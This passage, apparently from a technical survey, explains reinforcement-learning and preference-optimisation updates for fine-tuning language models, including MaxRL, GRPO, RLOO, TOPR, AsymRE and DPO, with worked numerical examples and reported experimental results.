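In a group of ten with one correct response, that response gets a weight of 9 and each of the others gets −1. With nine correct responses, each gets 0.11 and the incorrect one still gets −1. MaxRL skips groups with no correct response. With N responses per prompt, its average update then matches the first N − 1 terms of the expansion of log p. A larger group therefore brings the objective closer to log p, as well as reducing noise.

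The first test used image classification, where exact maximization of the log-probability is possible. REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL closely followed exact training given enough samples. On a million computer-generated mazes, a small transformer trained with MaxRL and four attempts per maze did better than one trained with RLOO and 128 attempts. MaxRL with 16 attempts also did better than GRPO with 128.

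The larger experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on all four benchmarks, but its clearer gain was in pass@k at large k. GRPO often lowered this below the original model's level, while MaxRL improved on both the original model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, sampling from the MaxRL models was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient.

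Heckel and colleagues tested the same advantage formula under the name Linear-R, along with two related weightings that favour hard prompts, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R. These weightings raised a Qwen2.5-3B base model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic puzzles from about 2.5% to about 80%, compared with 74% for RLOO and GRPO. All the methods performed similarly up to about 74%, after which only the new weightings kept improving, because many puzzles were still hard for the model. With a Llama-3.1-8B base model on grade-school mathematics, they did only slightly better than GRPO.

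The advantage disappeared with models that already reasoned fairly well after supervised training. On the MATH dataset, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 38% and ended between 53 and 56% with every method. The methods also did not differ notably on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Heckel and colleagues measured only pass@1, so their results don't show whether hard-prompt weights would have improved pass@k, as MaxRL did.

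The two studies differ on whether to train on groups in which every response fails. With these rewards, Linear-R gives every such response a weight of −1, which moves the policy away from its current attempts without indicating a better one. The MaxRL experiments worked better without these updates. Heckel and colleagues found that removing them from Plateau-R made training on the puzzles less stable and less successful. But on the grade-school problems, they had to switch the updates off for the first 50 to 100 steps, because nearly every group failed and the updates would have dominated the gradient. For MaxRL's formula, including failed groups adds only one more term to the expansion in expectation, so the disagreement is mostly about noise and step size.

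### Prompts whose rewards barely differ

Reward-weighted training learns slowly from a prompt if nearly all the policy's responses earn the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound on the expected gradient for a single prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

Here L is the response length in tokens, σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses to the prompt, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. If σ becomes 1,000 times smaller, the bound becomes 100 times smaller. The formula does not include the average reward, so the bound is as small for a prompt on which almost every response earns −0.9 as for one on which almost every response earns 0.9, even though the first has far more room for improvement.

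The expected gradient on each logit is π_k · (r_k − J). If all the probable responses have the same reward, r_k − J is close to zero for each of them. A better response with a tiny probability also adds very little, because its term is multiplied by π_k, so the whole gradient is small. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because it trains directly on a given good response, however improbable that response is under the model.

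Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two small, older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. On one of these, NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

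Poor sampling could have caused the same pattern, since a model can't learn from good answers it never produces. The team therefore also trained classifiers with so few labels that the researchers could calculate the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples with little initial variation, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

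Adam does not solve this problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which low-variation prompts still contribute almost nothing. On NarrativeQA, higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not improve the training reward of 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. Reducing the supervised phase to 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples still gave 96% of that reward. These experiments did not include reward models fitted to human preferences.

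Weights that favour hard prompts can counteract the shrinking gradient, but only if the group contains some successes. Suppose one logit determines whether an answer is correct, and the success probability p is 0.001. The expected gradient is about 0.001 for REINFORCE, about 0.03 for GRPO with its ideal multiplier, and almost 1 for log p. With groups of 16, however, nearly every group has no successes, so the expected gradient is only about 0.004 for GRPO and 0.016 for rejection sampling.

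Groups with identical rewards are common even on less extreme prompts. With eight responses and a success probability of 0.1 or 0.9, all eight rewards are equal 43% of the time, compared with less than 1% at 0.5. Equal rewards make every advantage zero, so GRPO's division can't produce an update from them. Training therefore needs prompts that the current policy solves only some of the time.

A reward model can avoid exact ties, but it must still distinguish between the policy's responses to the same prompt. It could rank a good response above a bad one every time and still train the policy slowly if the gap between their scores is tiny. Large differences between prompts don't help, since a group baseline removes them. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps, but it enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor. A reward model should therefore be tested on groups of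 responses from the policy it will train, as well as for accuracy on a general set of comparisons.

### Learning from successes and from failures

A baseline gives correct responses positive weights and incorrect ones negative weights. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of update separately by training Qwen models on mathematics. Training only on incorrect answers improved pass@k over the original model at every k they tested, up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, because the answers became less varied.

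The expected gradient cannot explain this difference. If R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, then on fresh samples

E[R · ∇ log π] = E[−(1 − R) · ∇ log π] = ∇p

because the two weights, R and R − 1, differ by a constant. Individual samples do differ, however. Suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with probability 0.45, a rare correct answer with probability 0.05 and an incorrect answer with probability 0.5, each with its own logit. An update on the common correct answer changes the three logits by (0.55, −0.05, −0.5), which pushes the rare correct answer down. An update against the incorrect answer changes them by (0.45, 0.05, −0.5), which raises both correct answers. The averages are the same because the rare answer gets a large boost whenever it is sampled. In small batches it is often absent, so training on successes alone can easily lose it.

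Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the balance between successes and failures on a larger scale. If a correct response has weight w_S and an incorrect one −w_F, they write the update as

m_S · g_S − m_F · g_F, where m_S = p · w_S and m_F = (1 − p) · w_F

Here g_S and g_F are the average log-likelihood gradients of correct and incorrect responses. The positive gradient mass, m_S, measures how strongly the update reinforces successes, and the negative gradient mass, m_F, measures how strongly it suppresses failures. With a group-mean baseline, both masses equal p(1 − p). The team varied the balance by dividing m_F by δ, so a δ of 0.5 doubles the weight on failures.

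The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, which had already had supervised training on reasoning traces, and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. Both were trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The table gives results in percent on the 454 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6. The baseline run subtracts the group's mean reward but omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

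| Weighting | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Group-mean baseline | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures weighted double (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Advantage multiplied by 1 − p | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

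Doubling the weight on failures gave fast early progress but worse final results on this benchmark. To explain why, Decugis and colleagues examined how training had changed the model's output layer, which turns internal activations into token scores. In the failure-weighted 7B runs, a single direction accounted for 78 to 96% of the change, compared with about 62% in the balanced runs. Incorrect programs differ in many ways, so their updates partly cancel, leaving a shared push against tokens that rarely appear in code, such as words in other languages. At 32B, the share was lower, at 46% for a failure-weighted run and 2% for the balanced one.

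These results are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that suppressing failures can preserve variety, but the benefit may disappear over a long run. Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test that the 7B model was not trained for, doubling the weight on failures gave a higher pass@1 than the balanced baseline (43.1% against 37.9%) and a slightly lower pass@100. Both differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty.

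FADE, short for Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, adjusts the weights during training. It multiplies the advantage by (1 − p)^(α − 1), where α starts as high as 3 and falls to 1 as the model solves more problems, so hard prompts get extra weight mainly at the start. It also tracks entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy drops below a target, δ falls below 1 and failures count for more. FADE reached its best pass@1 about 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting at 7B and 2,000 steps earlier at 32B. Its lead in final pass@1 was within the reported uncertainty at both sizes, but the gain in pass@100 was clearer.

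The paper defines δ so that values above 1 favour successes and values below 1 favour failures. The main text follows this definition when it attributes loss of entropy to a δ above 1, but a figure caption attributes the same loss to a δ below 1, which must be a mistake. An appendix also contradicts the main text by describing a δ above 1 as preserving diversity.

The entry for REINFORCE in the paper's list of methods has a similar problem. It gives a negative mass of 1 − p, which fits rewards of 1 and −1. But the paper defines rewards as 1 and 0, so failures have no weight and the negative mass is zero. The difference matters because, at the 7B model's initial success rate of about 0.3, REINFORCE learns only from successes with rewards of 1 and 0, but mostly from failures with rewards of 1 and −1.

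The theory of entropy loss is also doubtful. Decugis and colleagues derive a term, (m_S − m_F) times the entropy, that is supposed to make entropy fall faster when successes dominate. In their formula the term is positive in this case, so it would raise entropy. The term also conflicts with the baseline identity, which says that adding a constant to every weight leaves the expected update on fresh samples unchanged. Adding a constant therefore cannot affect entropy to first order, yet it changes m_S − m_F. The term comes from an approximation that does not preserve this identity.

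δ also does not isolate the effect of sign. The expected multiplier on ∇p is w_S + w_F, which for a group-mean baseline with δ = 0.5 is (1 − p) + 2p, or 1 + p. Doubling the weight on failures therefore also gives easy prompts a larger multiplier: 1.9 at p = 0.9, compared with 1.1 at p = 0.1. Some of the difference between the failure-weighted and balanced runs may come from this shift. A cleaner test would change the balance between w_S and w_F while rescaling each prompt's weights to keep their sum the same.

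## Training on old or fixed samples

Generating responses is slow, so developers want to use each one for more than one update. A strictly on-policy method also can't take its next step until it has generated and scored a new batch. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) points out that rewards that depend on code, web tasks or human feedback can take minutes or hours to arrive.

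Asynchronous systems avoid waiting by generating responses on some processors while training on others. By the time a response reaches the training software, the policy has usually changed.

Even a response sampled a moment ago can be slightly off-policy. Han and Hu explain that most systems generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with different software, such as Megatron-LM. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical, a problem known as training-inference mismatch.

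### Negative weights on a fixed response

A response with a weight of −1 in a fixed dataset contributes −log π(y|x) to the objective. This term grows without limit as the response becomes less probable, from 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to 23 at 10⁻¹⁰. If the response has its own logit, the gradient on that logit is −(1 − π), so the downward push also gets slightly stronger as the probability falls.

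With fresh samples, the response would appear less and less often, so the expected push, −π · (1 − π), would shrink to zero along with the response's probability.

A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its responses, so lowering the probability of some responses without limit can damage the rest. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own solutions to grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. With plain REINFORCE and no KL penalty, accuracy rose and then collapsed. By the end of training, most outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer.

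Subtracting the mean reward does not solve the problem. If μ is the policy that produced the data and the baseline is its average reward J_μ, the expected gradient for the logit of response k is μ_k · (r_k − J_μ). This does not depend on the current policy, so training repeats the same expected update indefinitely.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong response. The three possible responses, D, E and F, have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and probabilities under μ of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58, and the pushes are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. F is the best response, but E gets the strongest upward push because it is six times as common in the data, so the policy ends up always producing E.

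### Importance ratios

The standard correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), much as iw-SFT does. The average update then equals ∇J if μ can produce every response that π can.

The whole-response ratio is the product of the per-token ratios, so a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives about 21,000, and 0.99 gives about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate a batch. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each give an estimate only about as precise as 80 fresh ones would. At 4,000 tokens per response, the estimate depends almost entirely on a single response.

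Per-token ratios avoid the product by multiplying each token's term by that token's own ratio. However, they correct only for the choice of the next token, so the text before it is still weighted by how often the old model produced it. Suppose training has raised the probability of a sound first step from 0.5 to 0.9 and left everything after it unchanged. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so solutions with the sound step still supply half of the training signal for later tokens instead of 90%.

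Han and Hu show that per-token ratios give an unbiased gradient of a local approximation to the average reward, built around the sampling policy. Improving this approximation improves the true average reward if the new policy is close enough to the sampling policy. Even then, the new policy is only guaranteed to be better than the sampling policy, which may be several updates old.

Truncation limits the variance by capping the ratio, often at 1, but it introduces bias. In the earlier stale batch, the old policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the current one gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The whole-response ratios are 0.2, 0.33 and 4. Truncation reduces the 4 to 1, so C, which has the highest reward, gets only a quarter of its unbiased weight.

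| Weight on the old samples | Expected push on A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no ratio | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Reward × full ratio (the true gradient) | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.24 |
| Reward × truncated ratio | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| (Reward − 0.9) × truncated ratio | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.11 |

With the raw reward, truncation removes the push toward C. Subtracting the old samples' mean reward of 0.9 restores about half of it. A baseline therefore changes the expected update here, although it would not with untruncated ratios.

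Han and Hu explain the difference by treating the update as a covariance. The log-likelihood gradient averages to zero when multiplied by the full ratio, but not when multiplied by a truncated one, so with truncation, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. They instead estimate the covariance between the reward and the ratio-weighted gradient, which equals ∇J when the ratio is untruncated and does not change when a constant is added to every reward.

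One can estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient by subtracting the mean from either one. The group-mean baseline subtracts the sample mean of the reward, while score centering subtracts the expected value of the weighted gradient. With whole-response ratios, Han and Hu find that score centering adds nothing once the group mean is in use. With truncated or clipped per-token ratios, the group mean alone generally leaves a bias, so score centering is needed. The group mean is an average for the whole prompt, and the expected reward after a particular partial response can be very different.

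Clipping is another way to limit the ratios. In PPO and GRPO, the update on a token stops once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. Yao and colleagues tested whether the ratio or the clipping matters more for GRPO on old samples by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, removing the ratio from the weights barely changed the results, but REINFORCE without clipping collapsed.

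Widening the limits to 0.4 and 3 made the version without ratio weights learn faster, and it stayed stable except when all the data came from the initial policy. This version still needs stored old probabilities, because clipping uses the ratio to decide which tokens to skip.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues, treats good and bad responses differently:

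- if r ≥ 0, the weight is r
- if r < 0, the weight is r · min(π/μ, 1)

A good response keeps its full weight even if it has become rare under the current policy, so the model can relearn it quickly. With an importance ratio, a correct solution that had fallen to a hundredth of its original probability would get only a hundredth of the weight. Bad responses do get this ratio, so one that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets a tenth of its negative weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that reducing the weight on bad responses this way keeps the objective bounded, and that setting any minimum above zero for their ratio makes it unbounded.

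Their analysis of plain REINFORCE on old data shows what the baseline does. With a baseline c, the expected loss is

loss = constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − c · KL(μ ‖ π)

Here μ⁺ is the old policy restricted to responses with positive rewards and reweighted by those rewards, and μ⁻ is the same for negative rewards, using their absolute values. R⁺ and R⁻ are the total positive and negative reward under μ. Minimizing the loss pulls the policy toward responses with positive rewards and pushes it away from those with negative rewards. The last term pulls the policy toward all the old data if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive.

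A negative enough baseline makes plain REINFORCE stable by removing the negative weights. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives weights of 2 and 0, so the model trains only on successes, whereas TOPR also trains on failures.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The model trained for one pass over these fixed solutions, which it had generated itself, with no baseline or KL penalty. On GSM8K, TOPR reached the highest accuracy. DPO, which trained on up to 16 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, came second but well behind. PPO stopped improving early because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range, and plain REINFORCE collapsed. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy on single attempts.

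This is a fair test of how each update behaves on a fixed dataset without other safeguards. It is weaker evidence about REINFORCE with a KL penalty, or about PPO in its usual setting, where new samples arrive after a few updates.

Further tests show where TOPR's advantage comes from:

- **Training on failures:** Removing the incorrect solutions gave stable training but substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K.
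- **Truncating the ratio:** In the default setup, untruncated importance ratios did as well as TOPR, because a cap on the gradient's length hid their growing variance. The team then raised the cap from 1 to 100 and used a dataset with 60% failures. TOPR still improved the model, but untruncated ratios made it worse, with 31% bad outputs compared with 12% for the original model.
- **Full weight on successes:** Truncating the ratio on successes as well gave a slightly higher peak accuracy, but it did much worse when successes had little weight in the training data.

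The best balance gave failures most of the weight. Le Roux and colleagues built datasets in which 10% or 50% of the solutions were correct, then varied the baseline to change the effective share of successes. For rewards of 1 and −1, a true share p becomes

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

Accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10 to 20% for both datasets. The dataset with 50% successes needs a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8 to reach that share.

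Choosing the samples directly worked slightly better than shifting the baseline. In a test with several rounds of generation and training, the team drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with random failures. This method reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. On MATH, it helped less in the early rounds, when correct solutions were scarce.

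The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If these figures count unreadable verdicts as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so better formatting explains only part of the gain.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues stabilize training without ratios, by lowering the baseline. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE or AsymRE, gives each response the weight

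r − (r̄ + δV)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and δV is a small negative number, about −0.1 in their experiments. Lowering the baseline increases the weight on successes and reduces it on failures. The reasoning is that the current policy has less to learn from another policy's mistakes, which it may be unlikely to make.

Later papers disagree about the sign of the baseline shift. Yao and colleagues describe the method as lowering the baseline, as does *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). Decugis and colleagues use the same formula but give a recommended shift of +0.01 and list the method among those that favour learning from failures. The negative sign is correct, because the original paper recommends a negative shift and warns against a positive one on both theoretical and experimental grounds.

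The theory covers a policy with a separate logit for each response. If the baseline b is below the old policy's average reward J_μ, training on a fixed dataset ends at

π(y) = max(0, μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − τ) / (J_μ − b)

where τ makes the probabilities add up to one. If b is no higher than the lowest reward, τ is zero and the result is an ordinary weighted fit. As b rises, more responses drop out completely. Once b reaches J_μ, usually only one response survives, and it need not be the best.

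For responses D, E and F, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and an old average reward of 0.58, the formula gives:

| Baseline b | D | E | F | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

All three baselines improve on the old average, as Arnal and colleagues prove for any baseline below J_μ. But the best response, F, disappears once b reaches 0.4, and later rounds of sampling can't recover it. With b = 0.3, F survives, and each later round multiplies its odds relative to E by 1.4. Improving the average therefore doesn't guarantee keeping the best response, which requires a low enough baseline. A very low baseline, however, makes progress slow.

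Arnal and colleagues tested the method on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1 and eight responses per problem. They updated the policy that generated the samples only once every 250 training steps. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, while a δV of −0.1 made training more stable. Larger positive values brought the collapse sooner. Training accuracy tended to rise as negative values approached zero, so the best setting is close to the ones that cause collapse. δV must also scale with the rewards, so −0.1 for rewards of 1 and −1 corresponds to −0.05 for rewards of 1 and 0.

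AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy in these off-policy tests, though Arnal and colleagues call for more testing before drawing firm conclusions. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* later reported an average of 48.4 for AsymRE and 46.4 for GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, but GRPO scored higher on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

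TOPR did best with most of the weight on failures, whereas AsymRE reduces that weight. The methods can treat failures differently because TOPR's ratio already shrinks the update against a failed response as that response becomes less likely. AsymRE has no such ratio, so it has to limit the influence of failures in advance.

When every response in a group fails, the mean reward is −1 and the lower baseline is −1.1, so each failed response gets a weight of +0.1. With fresh samples these updates would cancel on average, but with old samples they pull the policy back toward its earlier failures. Yao and colleagues derive the same pull toward the old data that appears in the four-part loss.

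### When the old probabilities are missing

TOPR and clipping both need the probability of every token under the policy that generated it. An asynchronous system therefore has to store these probabilities, keep them aligned with the tokens and record which version of the policy produced them. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that need only the current policy's probabilities.

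Their simpler method, SPO, multiplies negative advantages by a fixed number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues report that this made training substantially more stable. With rewards of 1 and 0, SPO is closely related to AsymRE, as *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes. Unlike AsymRE, SPO gives no weight to a group in which every response fails.

The paper's main method, ASymPO, divides each response's loss by its average negative log-probability per token. That average is about 0.1 when tokens typically have probability 0.9, and 2.3 when they typically have probability 0.1, so the less likely response gets a much smaller coefficient. This addresses a common instability in which old failed responses have become so improbable that they dominate the loss.

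Liu and colleagues prove that ASymPO exactly balances the positive and negative parts of the loss, but the value of the loss does not determine the update. ASymPO has the same gradient as a loss equal to the advantage times the logarithm of the average negative log-probability. For a failure, this objective is still unbounded as the response's probability approaches zero, though it changes far more slowly than the original. SPO also leaves the objective unbounded, because its multiplier never reaches zero.

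### Group-relative updates as an off-policy method

The policy gradient derivation requires fresh samples, but Yao and colleagues derive the group-mean update without that requirement. They start from a reward objective with a KL penalty that keeps the next policy near the current one, π_t. At the optimum, the quantity

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x))

is the same for every response to a prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore define a loss equal to the squared difference in this quantity between each pair of responses in a group, summed over all pairs. Before the first step, π equals π_t and every log-ratio is zero. The gradient of the loss then reduces to the familiar update, with each response weighted by r_i − r̄. The derivation makes no assumption about where the responses came from.

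This explains why the update can be useful on old data, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated updates find the best policy. A few old samples may also be unrepresentative of the full set of possible responses. The example with D, E and F comes from the same paper.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask what an off-policy update needs in order to leave the best policy unchanged on average. They consider updates that combine a weight on each response, a baseline for each prompt and, optionally, a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the weights at the best policy must equal whole-response importance ratios, up to a constant factor for each prompt. With the penalty, the update can instead use a baseline equal to the best achievable penalized reward.

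The second option works because the best penalized policy gives every response the same penalized reward. In the introductory example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the penalized reward r − log(π/π_ref) is 0.77 for all three responses under the best policy. Subtracting the group mean then makes every advantage zero, whichever policy produced the samples.

The KL penalty must be part of the reward before the group mean is subtracted. Many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty and so lose this guarantee on old samples. Even with the guarantee, training may not reach the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gap in reward, but it requires data that cover every policy the model could represent.

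Lowering the baseline, as in AsymRE, weakens that requirement. The trained policy then competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Cao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, a standard approach in reinforcement learning from fixed data that avoids relying on responses about which the dataset has little information.

### Choosing an update for a fixed scored dataset

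The safest updates for a fixed dataset either have no negative weights or weaken a negative weight as the response becomes improbable.

| Update | Behaviour on a fixed dataset | Extra probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights only | Bounded, but the policy stays close to the data | None |
| TOPR | Bounded, and learns from failures | Old policy |
| KL penalty in the reward, group-mean baseline | Pushes reverse if a response moves too far | Reference model |
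| Clipped ratios | Updates on a token stop outside the clipping range | Old policy |
| AsymRE or scaled-down failures | More stable, but unbounded if any weight is negative | None |
| Plain negative weights | Unbounded, and prone to collapse | None |

If the dataset has plenty of good responses, fitting only those is the simplest choice. TOPR makes better use of a dataset in which most responses fail, but it needs the old probabilities, which often aren't available when another company's model wrote the responses. Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR only on data from the model being trained, and they expect numerical difficulties with data from a different model.

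The KL-penalized update needs only the reference model's probabilities, but it requires several scored responses per prompt. If β is 0.1 and a response scores 1 point below its group's mean, the update stops lowering the response's probability once it has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its value under the reference model. This assumes that the penalty terms of the other responses average zero.

AsymRE is harder to recommend for a dataset that never changes. Its guarantee applies to a policy with a separate logit for each response, and its language-model experiments refreshed the data every 250 steps. On a fixed dataset, setting the baseline to the lowest reward removes the remaining risk but also turns the method into weighted fitting.

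## How preference-pair methods differ

Many fixed datasets contain no scores and record only which of two responses a person or another model preferred. DPO trains directly on these pairs. Like a reward-weighted update with a baseline, its update uses the difference between two log-likelihood gradients, but it weights that difference using the policy's own probabilities instead of rewards.

### Deriving the DPO loss

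Rafailov and colleagues start from the ideal policy of the KL-penalized objective, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it has the same value for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

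The Bradley-Terry loss needs only this difference. DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and calls the right-hand side the margin, Δ:

Δ = β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

loss = −log σ(Δ)

The policy's implicit reward for a response is β · log(π/π_ref). In the introductory example, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy at β = 1 was (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). The implicit rewards of that policy are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

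In code, the loss needs four log-likelihoods per pair:

```
margin = beta * ((chosen_logp - ref_chosen_logp)
                 - (rejected_logp - ref_rejected_logp))
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-likelihoods for both responses in every pair before training starts. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by 50%.

### The weight on a pair

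Write s_w and s_l for the log-likelihood gradients of the preferred and the dispreferred response. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), so a training step on one pair moves the parameters along

β · σ(−Δ) · (s_w − s_l)

The factor σ(−Δ) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, of the opposite of the recorded choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when π equals π_ref and Δ is zero. It falls to 0.12 when Δ reaches 2, and it is 0.88 when Δ is −2, which means the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy has not yet separated in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

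Because β multiplies the log-ratios, the factor changes slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means the odds of the preferred response over the other have been multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The change per token is modest if the response is several hundred tokens long.

RLOO with two samples has an update of almost the same form. Each response's baseline is the other's reward, so the average over the two is

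½ · [(r₁ − r₂) · s₁ + (r₂ − r₁) · s₂] = ((r₁ − r₂)/2) · (s₁ − s₂)

If one pair of responses has rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.9 and 0.1, RLOO gives the first pair a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 0.40. DPO with β = 0.1 gives both a weight of 0.05 at the start of training, because the label records only which response won.

Disagreement between labelers can still give DPO information about the size of the gap. If a fraction P of them prefer response 1, the average DPO update on the pair is β · (P − σ(Δ)) · (s₁ − s₂), where Δ is now the margin of response 1 over response 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P is 0.525 for the narrow gap and 0.690 for the wide one. The average weights at the start are then 0.0025 and 0.019, a ratio of 7.6, close to RLOO's ratio of 8. With one label per pair, this holds only on average over many similar pairs. If a judge always picks the higher-scoring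 response, the labels carry no information about the size of the gap.

| | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts, and a scorer for any response | Prompts with labelled pairs of responses |
| Size of the reward gap | Scales each update | Missing from a single label |
| Responses | Fresh samples from the current policy | Usually a fixed set |
| Pull toward the reference model | Only with an added KL penalty | Part of the loss, but only through the labelled responses |
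| Optimum under ideal conditions | Highest average reward, or π* with the penalty | π* for the reward that the labels imply |

### Groups as collections of pairs

The resemblance also holds for larger groups, because RLOO's update equals the average of the two-sample update over all pairs in the group. With rewards of 1 and 0, only pairs of one correct and one incorrect response contribute, since the rewards in every other pair are equal.

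GRPO has a similar form. In a group of two with different rewards, its advantages are always 1 and −1, so the update doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap, like DPO's update with a single preference label. For larger groups with right-or-wrong rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a sum of contrasts over all correct-incorrect pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the same structure for the gradient, ignoring clipping, and concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights.

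That equivalence concerns only the direction of the update on a given pair. It does not cover the weights, which determine which prompts improve first and where training ends. GRPO also forms its pairs from recent samples, while DPO usually takes them from a fixed dataset.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, examined 33 methods and reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO. He tested whether a loss can be reduced to a difference between two response scores, with a weight that depends only on the prompt. GRPO's loss can't, because the weight it gives a pair depends on the other responses in the group. In a group of ten, for example, the advantages of a correct and an incorrect response differ by 3.3 if one response is correct and by 2 if five are.

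Gaikwad also lists RLOO as group-dependent, which is doubtful. In a group of ten with rewards of 1 and 0, RLOO's advantages for a correct and an incorrect response differ by about 1.1, whatever the other eight rewards are. RLOO still differs from DPO because RLOO's weight contains the reward gap.

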